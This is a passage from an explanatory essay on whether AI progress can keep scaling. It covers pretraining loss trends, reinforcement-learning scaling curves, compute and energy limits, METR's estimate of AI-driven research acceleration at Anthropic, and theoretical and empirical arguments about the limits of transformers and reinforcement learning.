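| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
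| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict code equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts it better than o3 and scores 12 points lower.

The same losses give little evidence that pretraining has stopped improving models. Between GPT-3.5's release in November 2022 and GPT-4.5's in February 2025, the loss fell by about 0.11. By November 2026 it had fallen by about as much again, in less time. Anthropic's curve looks similar. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve ends with three unreleased models, and that the November model shows a large further drop in loss and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. The companies used more computation and improved their methods over this period, so the curves don't show what a fixed training recipe would have achieved.

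Pachocki published the numbers because he wants AI companies to use them to pace development. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Counting training computation would be simpler, but a company that finds a more efficient method can build a stronger model with the same amount of computation. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to computation for this reason, but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

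Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling study, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and a company can shift the number by changing how it trains or how it formats the test. A cap on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how steeply the loss curves fall. He wants to combine loss with other measures, including general ability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

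Kaplan's objections seem right about limits, and the table above is good evidence for them. They are weaker objections to using perplexity for forecasting. A long series of perplexity scores from one company, measured on the same private text, is about as clean a record of pretraining progress as outsiders are likely to get.

### The S-curve of reinforcement learning

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a formula for reinforcement learning has to level off somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve with an explicit top:

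*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*s*)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after *C* units of training computation, and *R*₀ is the share before training. *R*max is the upper asymptote, the success rate that the curve approaches. *C*mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 21%, its asymptote is 61%, and *s* is 1. At *C*mid it succeeds 41% of the time. With ten times as much computation it reaches about 57%, and with a hundred times as much, 60.6%. The second tenfold increase adds about 3 points, and a third would add less than half a point.

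In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program could mark. They held back 1,000 problems and regularly had the model attempt each one 16 times. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time, and it closely predicted the results for the next 50,000. Their best recipe had an asymptote of 61%, and repeated runs suggested a margin of about 2 points either way.

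That asymptote, *R*max, applies only to one recipe, model and set of problems, so it isn't a strict ceiling. Much of the paper is about ways to change it. With an earlier version of the recipe, doing the arithmetic in the network's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated asymptote from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens rather than 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the asymptote. Training on larger batches of problems did the same. A larger model had a much higher asymptote, and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

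It is also unclear how often the S-shape is visible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared it with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because the S-curve flattens only late in training, after the point where most runs stop. Forecasts of scores at up to twice the computation used for fitting were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

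### Ord's case that rewards are an expensive way to learn

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning would become too expensive to keep driving progress at the same rate. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares how much a model can learn from a given amount of computation. In pretraining, every token provides feedback. At a loss of 1.94, each token carries about 2.8 bits of information, so 10,000 tokens carry about 28,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes a 10,000-token solution and finds out only whether it was right gets at most one bit. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

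*How Well Does RL Scale?* examines the charts that OpenAI published with o1. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but the slope for reinforcement learning was about half the slope for inference. An improvement that took 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Ord attributes the rapid early progress to how little computation reinforcement learning used at first. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Starting from 3.75%, a tenfold increase raises total training computation by about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and with further tenfold increases the multiplier approaches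 ten.

One reply is that bits are a poor measure of what a model gains. Most of the information in pretraining text is about names, phrasing and other details that help little with problem-solving, while the single bit from a marked solution is about the ability the developer wants. The model also already knows a lot, so reinforcement learning mainly has to teach it to use that knowledge. The capability scores above fit this view. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points with no change in loss, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but gained only 10 points.

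Another reply, which Khatri and colleagues' results suggest, is that the slope Ord measured isn't fixed. Better training recipes and stronger pretrained models both increase the gains from each hour of reinforcement learning. Overall progress also sped up as the method spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the growth rate of its capabilities index rose by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

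That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ord also expected fast progress while reinforcement learning took up little of the budget. His calculation of what happens once it takes up a large share still holds if the training method stays the same. Developers have so far avoided the slowdown he predicted by changing the method, but nobody has shown that they can do so indefinitely.

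Inference compute has its own shrinking returns. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one right answer, and a hundred give 63%. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, reaching 63% takes 10,000 attempts, and if it is zero, more attempts don't help. The user also needs a way to recognize the right answer, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for a business plan. Letting a model reason at length usually works better than drawing separate attempts, but with either method the user pays again for each new question, while a developer pays for training once.

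Falling prices have so far made the computation that scaling requires much easier to afford. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling roughly 40-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs 1,600 times too much becomes affordable in two years.

### Text, chips, power and money

The standard study of the inputs to scaling is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. Epoch asked whether computation for the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when runs would reach about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. It concluded that this was probably feasible. Epoch estimated that electricity was the tightest constraint, limiting runs to about 2 × 10^29 operations, followed by chip production at about 9 × 10^29. Both estimates had wide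 ranges.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations. At 200 tokens per parameter, a ratio more like that of a small model built to be cheap, a run of only 2.7 × 10^27 operations would use up the same text.

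By late 2026, developers had entered the period in which Epoch expected text to run out. Their disclosures don't show how much is left, but falling pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a shortage hasn't yet stopped pretraining from improving. Reinforcement learning depends more on a supply of good problems than on text. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 53,000 problems, going through the set several times.

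Chips and power seem further from their limits. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022). Its 2024 study had estimated that the equivalent of about 100 million H100s could be available for a single training run by 2030. Epoch AI's tracking of construction sites in late 2025 showed several US data centers on course to reach about a gigawatt of power each during 2026.

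An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a gigawatt can power about 700,000 of them. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would complete roughly 2.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Newer chips would complete considerably more with the same power.

Yet the training runs behind some of the strongest models were surprisingly small. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each, 机器之心 reports. A run of 10^26 operations would take about four days at the gigawatt site above. If training computation had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in early 2023, the largest runs would have reached about 2.6 × 10^27 by the autumn of 2026. Most of that year's Claude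 models therefore used less than a twenty-fifth of that amount.

Anthropic's final training runs were probably not the main use of its computers. Companies also need computing capacity to serve customers and to test ideas before a large run. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage could therefore slow progress by limiting experiments, even when a company has ample capacity for a single training run. Forecasters also can't infer a model's strength from its training computation, or its training computation from its strength, as confidently as many have.

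Money has come in faster than the 2024 trends required. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic then raised about $81 billion by going public in November, according to the Associated Press.

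Money must eventually limit how fast training runs can grow. If a run costs $1 billion and the cost triples each year, it will reach $729 billion after six years and almost $20 trillion after nine, about two thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. Unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, spending on computation can't keep growing at recent rates far into the 2030s. Scaling would then slow to whatever pace the economy could support, but it wouldn't stop.

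### Getting more from the same computation

All of these limits apply to physical computation, and developers need less of it each year to reach a given result. Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery is one reason. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that dividing a budget between model size and text by their law, instead of the 2020 law, had the effect of as much as a 1.75-fold increase in computation for a model the size of GPT-2, and as much as a fourfold increase for PaLM, a far larger Google model. Across all kinds of improvement, the paper found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year.

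*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year. It places models that took different tests on one common scale of ability, then estimates how the training computation needed to reach a given point on that scale fell over time. At that rate, a developer with the same computers gets the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computation in about two years and seven months. If its physical computation also grows fourfold a year, the combined growth is 24-fold a year, and the hundredfold increase takes less than a year and a half. In Hoffmann's formula, that increase lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81.

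Better methods may account for a larger share of recent gains than outside estimates suggest. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in AI ability in recent years, and that public estimates of how much computation Anthropic uses have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent models, they will credit computation with gains that came from better methods.

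Efficiency gains also have limits. The savings from Hoffmann's law were larger for larger models, and if other improvements behave the same way, some of the measured progress depended on growing computation. Researchers also need computers to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A halt in the supply of chips would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too, though nobody knows by how much. A more efficient method of predicting text approaches the same *E* with less computation but does not lower it.

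### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI systems now do some of the research that produces these gains. If they speed it up enough, efficiency could grow faster than any historical estimate suggests. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use.

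METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Progress that took two years at the earlier pace would take one year at the central estimate, about 18 months at the low end and 8 months at the high end. Progress was already fast in the earlier period, since almost all of it came after the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI measured.

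The main public evidence is the capability index from the table of OpenAI models above. On that index, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure: the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

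The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to believe. He also recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

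Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

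Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR states that Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, adds that METR could not publish Anthropic's own view of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs rather than better training methods. Anthropic also didn't let METR assess how the company divides computation between making models more capable and making them safer.

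The missing evidence could strengthen or weaken the case for a doubling. METR had seen it when it settled on a factor of two, and says much of it has several plausible interpretations. The public evidence alone supports some acceleration quite well, but a doubling less well. It is also limited as evidence about messy work without clear answers, because the index mostly measures tasks that a program can mark.

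Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

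Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also extrapolates the trend. If the acceleration compounds, with each faster generation of models speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on factors such as the supply of computers for experiments and the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the speed-up fades even though AI is doing more of the work.

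## Are there abilities that current methods cannot reach?

A strict ceiling, unlike shrinking returns or scarce inputs, would put some abilities out of reach at any scale. Researchers have published several mathematical proofs that sound as if they establish such a ceiling.

### One pass through a transformer

Most leading language models are transformers, networks that have a fixed number of layers and run through them once to produce each token. In each layer, every position in the text can gather information from the positions before it. A longer text therefore adds parallel computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

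Suppose someone lines up five different cups, reads out a list of instructions such as "swap the first and fourth", and asks for the final order. A person would update the order after each instruction. A network that has to answer at once could combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would handle 1,000 instructions in ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the network has a fixed number of layers. Unless there is a cleverer shortcut, any given network will fail on a long enough list.

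*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) states that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The cup puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class which contains TC⁰, so a TC⁰ circuit that solved it could be adapted to solve everything in NC¹. The result therefore rests on the "standard assumption" that the two classes differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

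Writing out the reasoning lifts this limit, because the model reads what it has written before it produces the next token. If it writes down the order of the cups after every instruction, each new order takes only one easy update. For an input of *n* tokens and *t*(*n*) written steps, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. It includes everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. It includes nothing that needs much more than *t*(*n*) + log *n* units of memory. The number of steps matters a great deal:

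| Written steps | Rough number for 1,000 input tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little more; it still can't always tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Linear | 1,000 | Track the cups, or simulate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Solve the one-way street problem |
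| Any fixed power of *n* | Varies | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer. They also show only that some setting of the network's values would work, not that training will produce it. Writing out a million steps would take a lot of compute.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what an already trained model can do without its written reasoning. The researchers trained small transformers on a version of the cup puzzle with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote out their reasoning solved every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased that reasoning just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer without written reasoning solved only short lists of instructions, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

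The researchers also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, probably because the models could still read the answer, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. These drops show that the models relied on their written reasoning. They don't establish the best score possible without it, since a model trained to reason in writing may be unusually bad at solving problems any other way.

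The theorem therefore limits what a model can do in a single pass, but people don't use these models that way for hard problems. A model can write thousands of steps, and an agent with a terminal can run a program to do a long calculation. The remaining limits are mostly those of any computer, and people presumably share them.

### What "hallucination is inevitable" means

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that no training procedure can eliminate all hallucinations, at least under their definitions. They treat a model as any computer program that always gives an answer, and the truth as a function that gives each question exactly one right answer. A model hallucinates if, however long its training lasts, it gets at least one question wrong.

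The proof borrows a method that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. List all the models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. List all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Then choose the truth so that, for every *i*,

*f*(*s*ᵢ) ≠ *h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)

The right answer to the first question is anything except the first model's answer, the right answer to the second is anything except the second model's, and so on down the list. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the right answer to question *i* also differs from the answers all earlier models give to it, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

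The proof is sound, but it is weaker than its title suggests. It shows that for any list of models, there is some possible set of correct answers that every model gets partly wrong, and it constructs this set by making the correct answers differ from the models' answers. Facts about sharks or tax law don't depend on what a model answers. The argument also applies to every computer program, so it doesn't identify a weakness specific to neural networks. And because the proof allows only one right answer to each question, "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination, even though a model that gives this answer isn't making anything up.

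The theorem also leaves open how often a model will be wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can together make up a tiny share of what people ask. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million characters fails on infinitely many questions, but if only one user in a billion asks anything that long, hardly anyone will notice. However, "enough" data might be far more than anyone could collect, so the result doesn't guarantee that real models will become reliable.

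Xu and colleagues discuss a result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that is closer to practice. It sets a minimum rate at which a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities will hallucinate, even if its training data contains no errors. Later training can change those probabilities or teach the model to decline to answer, so this isn't a permanent limit either.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

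A training method can limit a model's abilities even when the network itself could support more. Because reinforcement learning builds on successful attempts, it may only teach a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, pretraining would set the limit on what reinforcement learning could achieve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what it can do at all.

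Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A, so average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

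Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using several families of open models. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what the smaller model could solve.

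One reply is that pass@*k* counts lucky answers, since a model with enough attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a solution only if the answer was right and another AI model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every *k* tested, up to 1,024.

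They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%. The mean reward is then 0.26 and its standard deviation about 0.44. Under the advantage formula from DeepSeek's recipe, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning −0.36, so training favors correct reasoning without checking it.

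Luck probably isn't the full explanation, though. Yue and colleagues had read the solutions to the hardest problems in an easier set. For 24 of the 25 that the base model solved, at least one of its solutions was properly reasoned.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct counterexample. The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before returning to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

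The base model's zero successes in 128 attempts don't quite prove that it had no chance, but it is hard to argue that training only made an existing ability more reliable. The new skills had limits. In a separate set of tasks on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder cases and combinations of familiar ones fairly well, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

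Work from 2026 mostly supports what Yue and colleagues found about ordinary training, but it also shows ways around the limitation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Longer training did produce a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

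In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only one way of solving a type of arithmetic problem stopped improving at about 50% or 60%. A model that had seen two ways did better, because reinforcement learning taught it when to use each. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the smaller model's ability and ran reinforcement learning again, repeating this for three rounds. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models.

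So the method does seem to have a ceiling when a model practices only on problems that it either solves or fails outright, though partial credit and a few worked examples can raise it. All these experiments also used small models and far less training than the leading companies use. For a user, a model that succeeds nine times in ten can do something that a model succeeding once in a thousand can't, even if their pass@*k* scores are similar.

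### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, made headlines by reporting that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on hard enough puzzles. It used puzzles whose difficulty can be increased one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 8 disks take at least 255 and 10 take at least 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

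The researchers compared models that reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

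Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, found a serious mistake in the River Crossing test. The larger puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, which makes them unsolvable, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. When he asked for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Output limits also can't explain the whole collapse, since Lawsen estimated that the models had room for about 12 disks, and most failed before 9.

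Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time so that length was no longer an obstacle. The model still began failing the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, but it easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

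Some of the apparent collapse may come from small errors compounding over more moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36%, and 12 disks only 2%. Its scores fall sharply even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Compounding can't be the full explanation, since Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. The Apple study is still good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, repetitive procedures, but it is poor evidence of a hard limit, because making fewer mistakes per move, or checking for them, would let models solve larger puzzles.

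### Crossing the line at new knowledge

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people who believe language models have a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific thing the models would never do, and to change their minds if a model did it. Physical laws stop anyone from reaching the moon by building taller towers, but he knew of no such law for language models. Models had already partly overcome several popular candidates for a limit, including a fixed number of reasoning steps. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, though he found this hard to define. He still expected something to get in the way eventually, but had no idea what.

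Most of the experts the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* likewise called the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. Most of them also thought that scaling language models would be enough to automate most cognitive work, so the group was not especially skeptical.

AI can now solve research-level mathematics problems that were recently beyond it. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of such problems, the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Those problems had known answers, so they are an easier test than questions nobody can yet answer.

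In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem shows that, when answering yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer for most inputs. According to The Quantum Insider, the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote on his blog that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month. That conjecture, from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

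Most human proofs only recombine known ideas, and these proofs may do the same. If a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis that way, being restricted to recombination would not limit it much in mathematics.

Quanta Magazine's November 2026 report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* describes a case in which AI pushed an old method further without supplying the idea that would settle the main question. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.

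That fairly describes a limit in 2026, but it is not evidence of a permanent one, since no human has settled the question either. Mathematics also suits current methods better than any other subject, because a program can check a proof. A model that can prove theorems may still be poor at judging which research is worth doing.

### What the skeptics think is missing

The best-known skeptics make narrower claims than "AI can't do anything new", and some of those claims have survived 2026 much better than others.

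The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the main thing language models lack is the ability to learn on the job. A new employee is often not much use at first, but becomes valuable by picking up the firm's habits and learning from small mistakes. A language model starts each job with the same trained network. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. Some of AISI's experts also thought that human-level AI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving after its release.

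GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest form of Patel's claim, because the model learned the test's unfamiliar games without any change to its network. It did much better with a harness that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that good notes can do more than Patel's analogy implies. But the games are short, so playing them well doesn't show that a model could get much better at a job over six months at a company. Patel's claim is accurate for current products, but it's unclear whether it describes a limit of current methods, which could include longer memories and regular retraining.

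Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal model of how the world changes that a system can use to plan its actions. He proposes training networks on video and other sensory data to predict the important features of what comes next instead of every detail. He has also argued that a model writing one token at a time is bound to make mistakes, because the chance of an error-free answer shrinks with every token.

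That second argument has failed, since today's systems write long, correct proofs. It has the same form as the Tower of Hanoi calculation above and also assumes that a model never notices and fixes a mistake. The argument about the physical world is mostly untouched, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be no evidence that a model could run a household robot. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out how a small simulated world behaves, which is at least a step toward handling the physical one.

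Richard Sutton objects that language models imitate people. As an alternative, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, called in 2025 for agents that learn continuously from their own experience, with rewards that come from the world rather than from human judges. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, which is already standard practice, is learning from experience, though only during training and mostly on artificial tasks. The mathematical results also show that a system that starts by imitating people can go beyond them. Sutton's point about learning after release remains, and he and Patel largely agree on it.

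Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in late 2025 that models generalize much worse than people. He compared models to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student will win contests, but another who practiced for 100 hours and has a feel for the subject may well have the better career. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules.

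Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall looks badly wrong, though he can fairly say that many successful systems now rely on symbolic tools, namely code and proof checkers. The complaint about generalization has held up better. The robot-sorting model learned its puzzles perfectly, but similar training did little for problems that needed a new kind of solution. Models also need far more data than people do. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, whereas a teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words. This inefficiency could matter a lot where data is scarce, though it doesn't set a fixed limit on what models can learn.

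### Chollet's moving test

Among skeptics, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has done the most to make his doubts measurable. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and argued that high scores on familiar tasks can simply reflect a lot of practice. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version as the first major change of format, made to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to discover a goal.

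| Test | Type of task | Leading scores |
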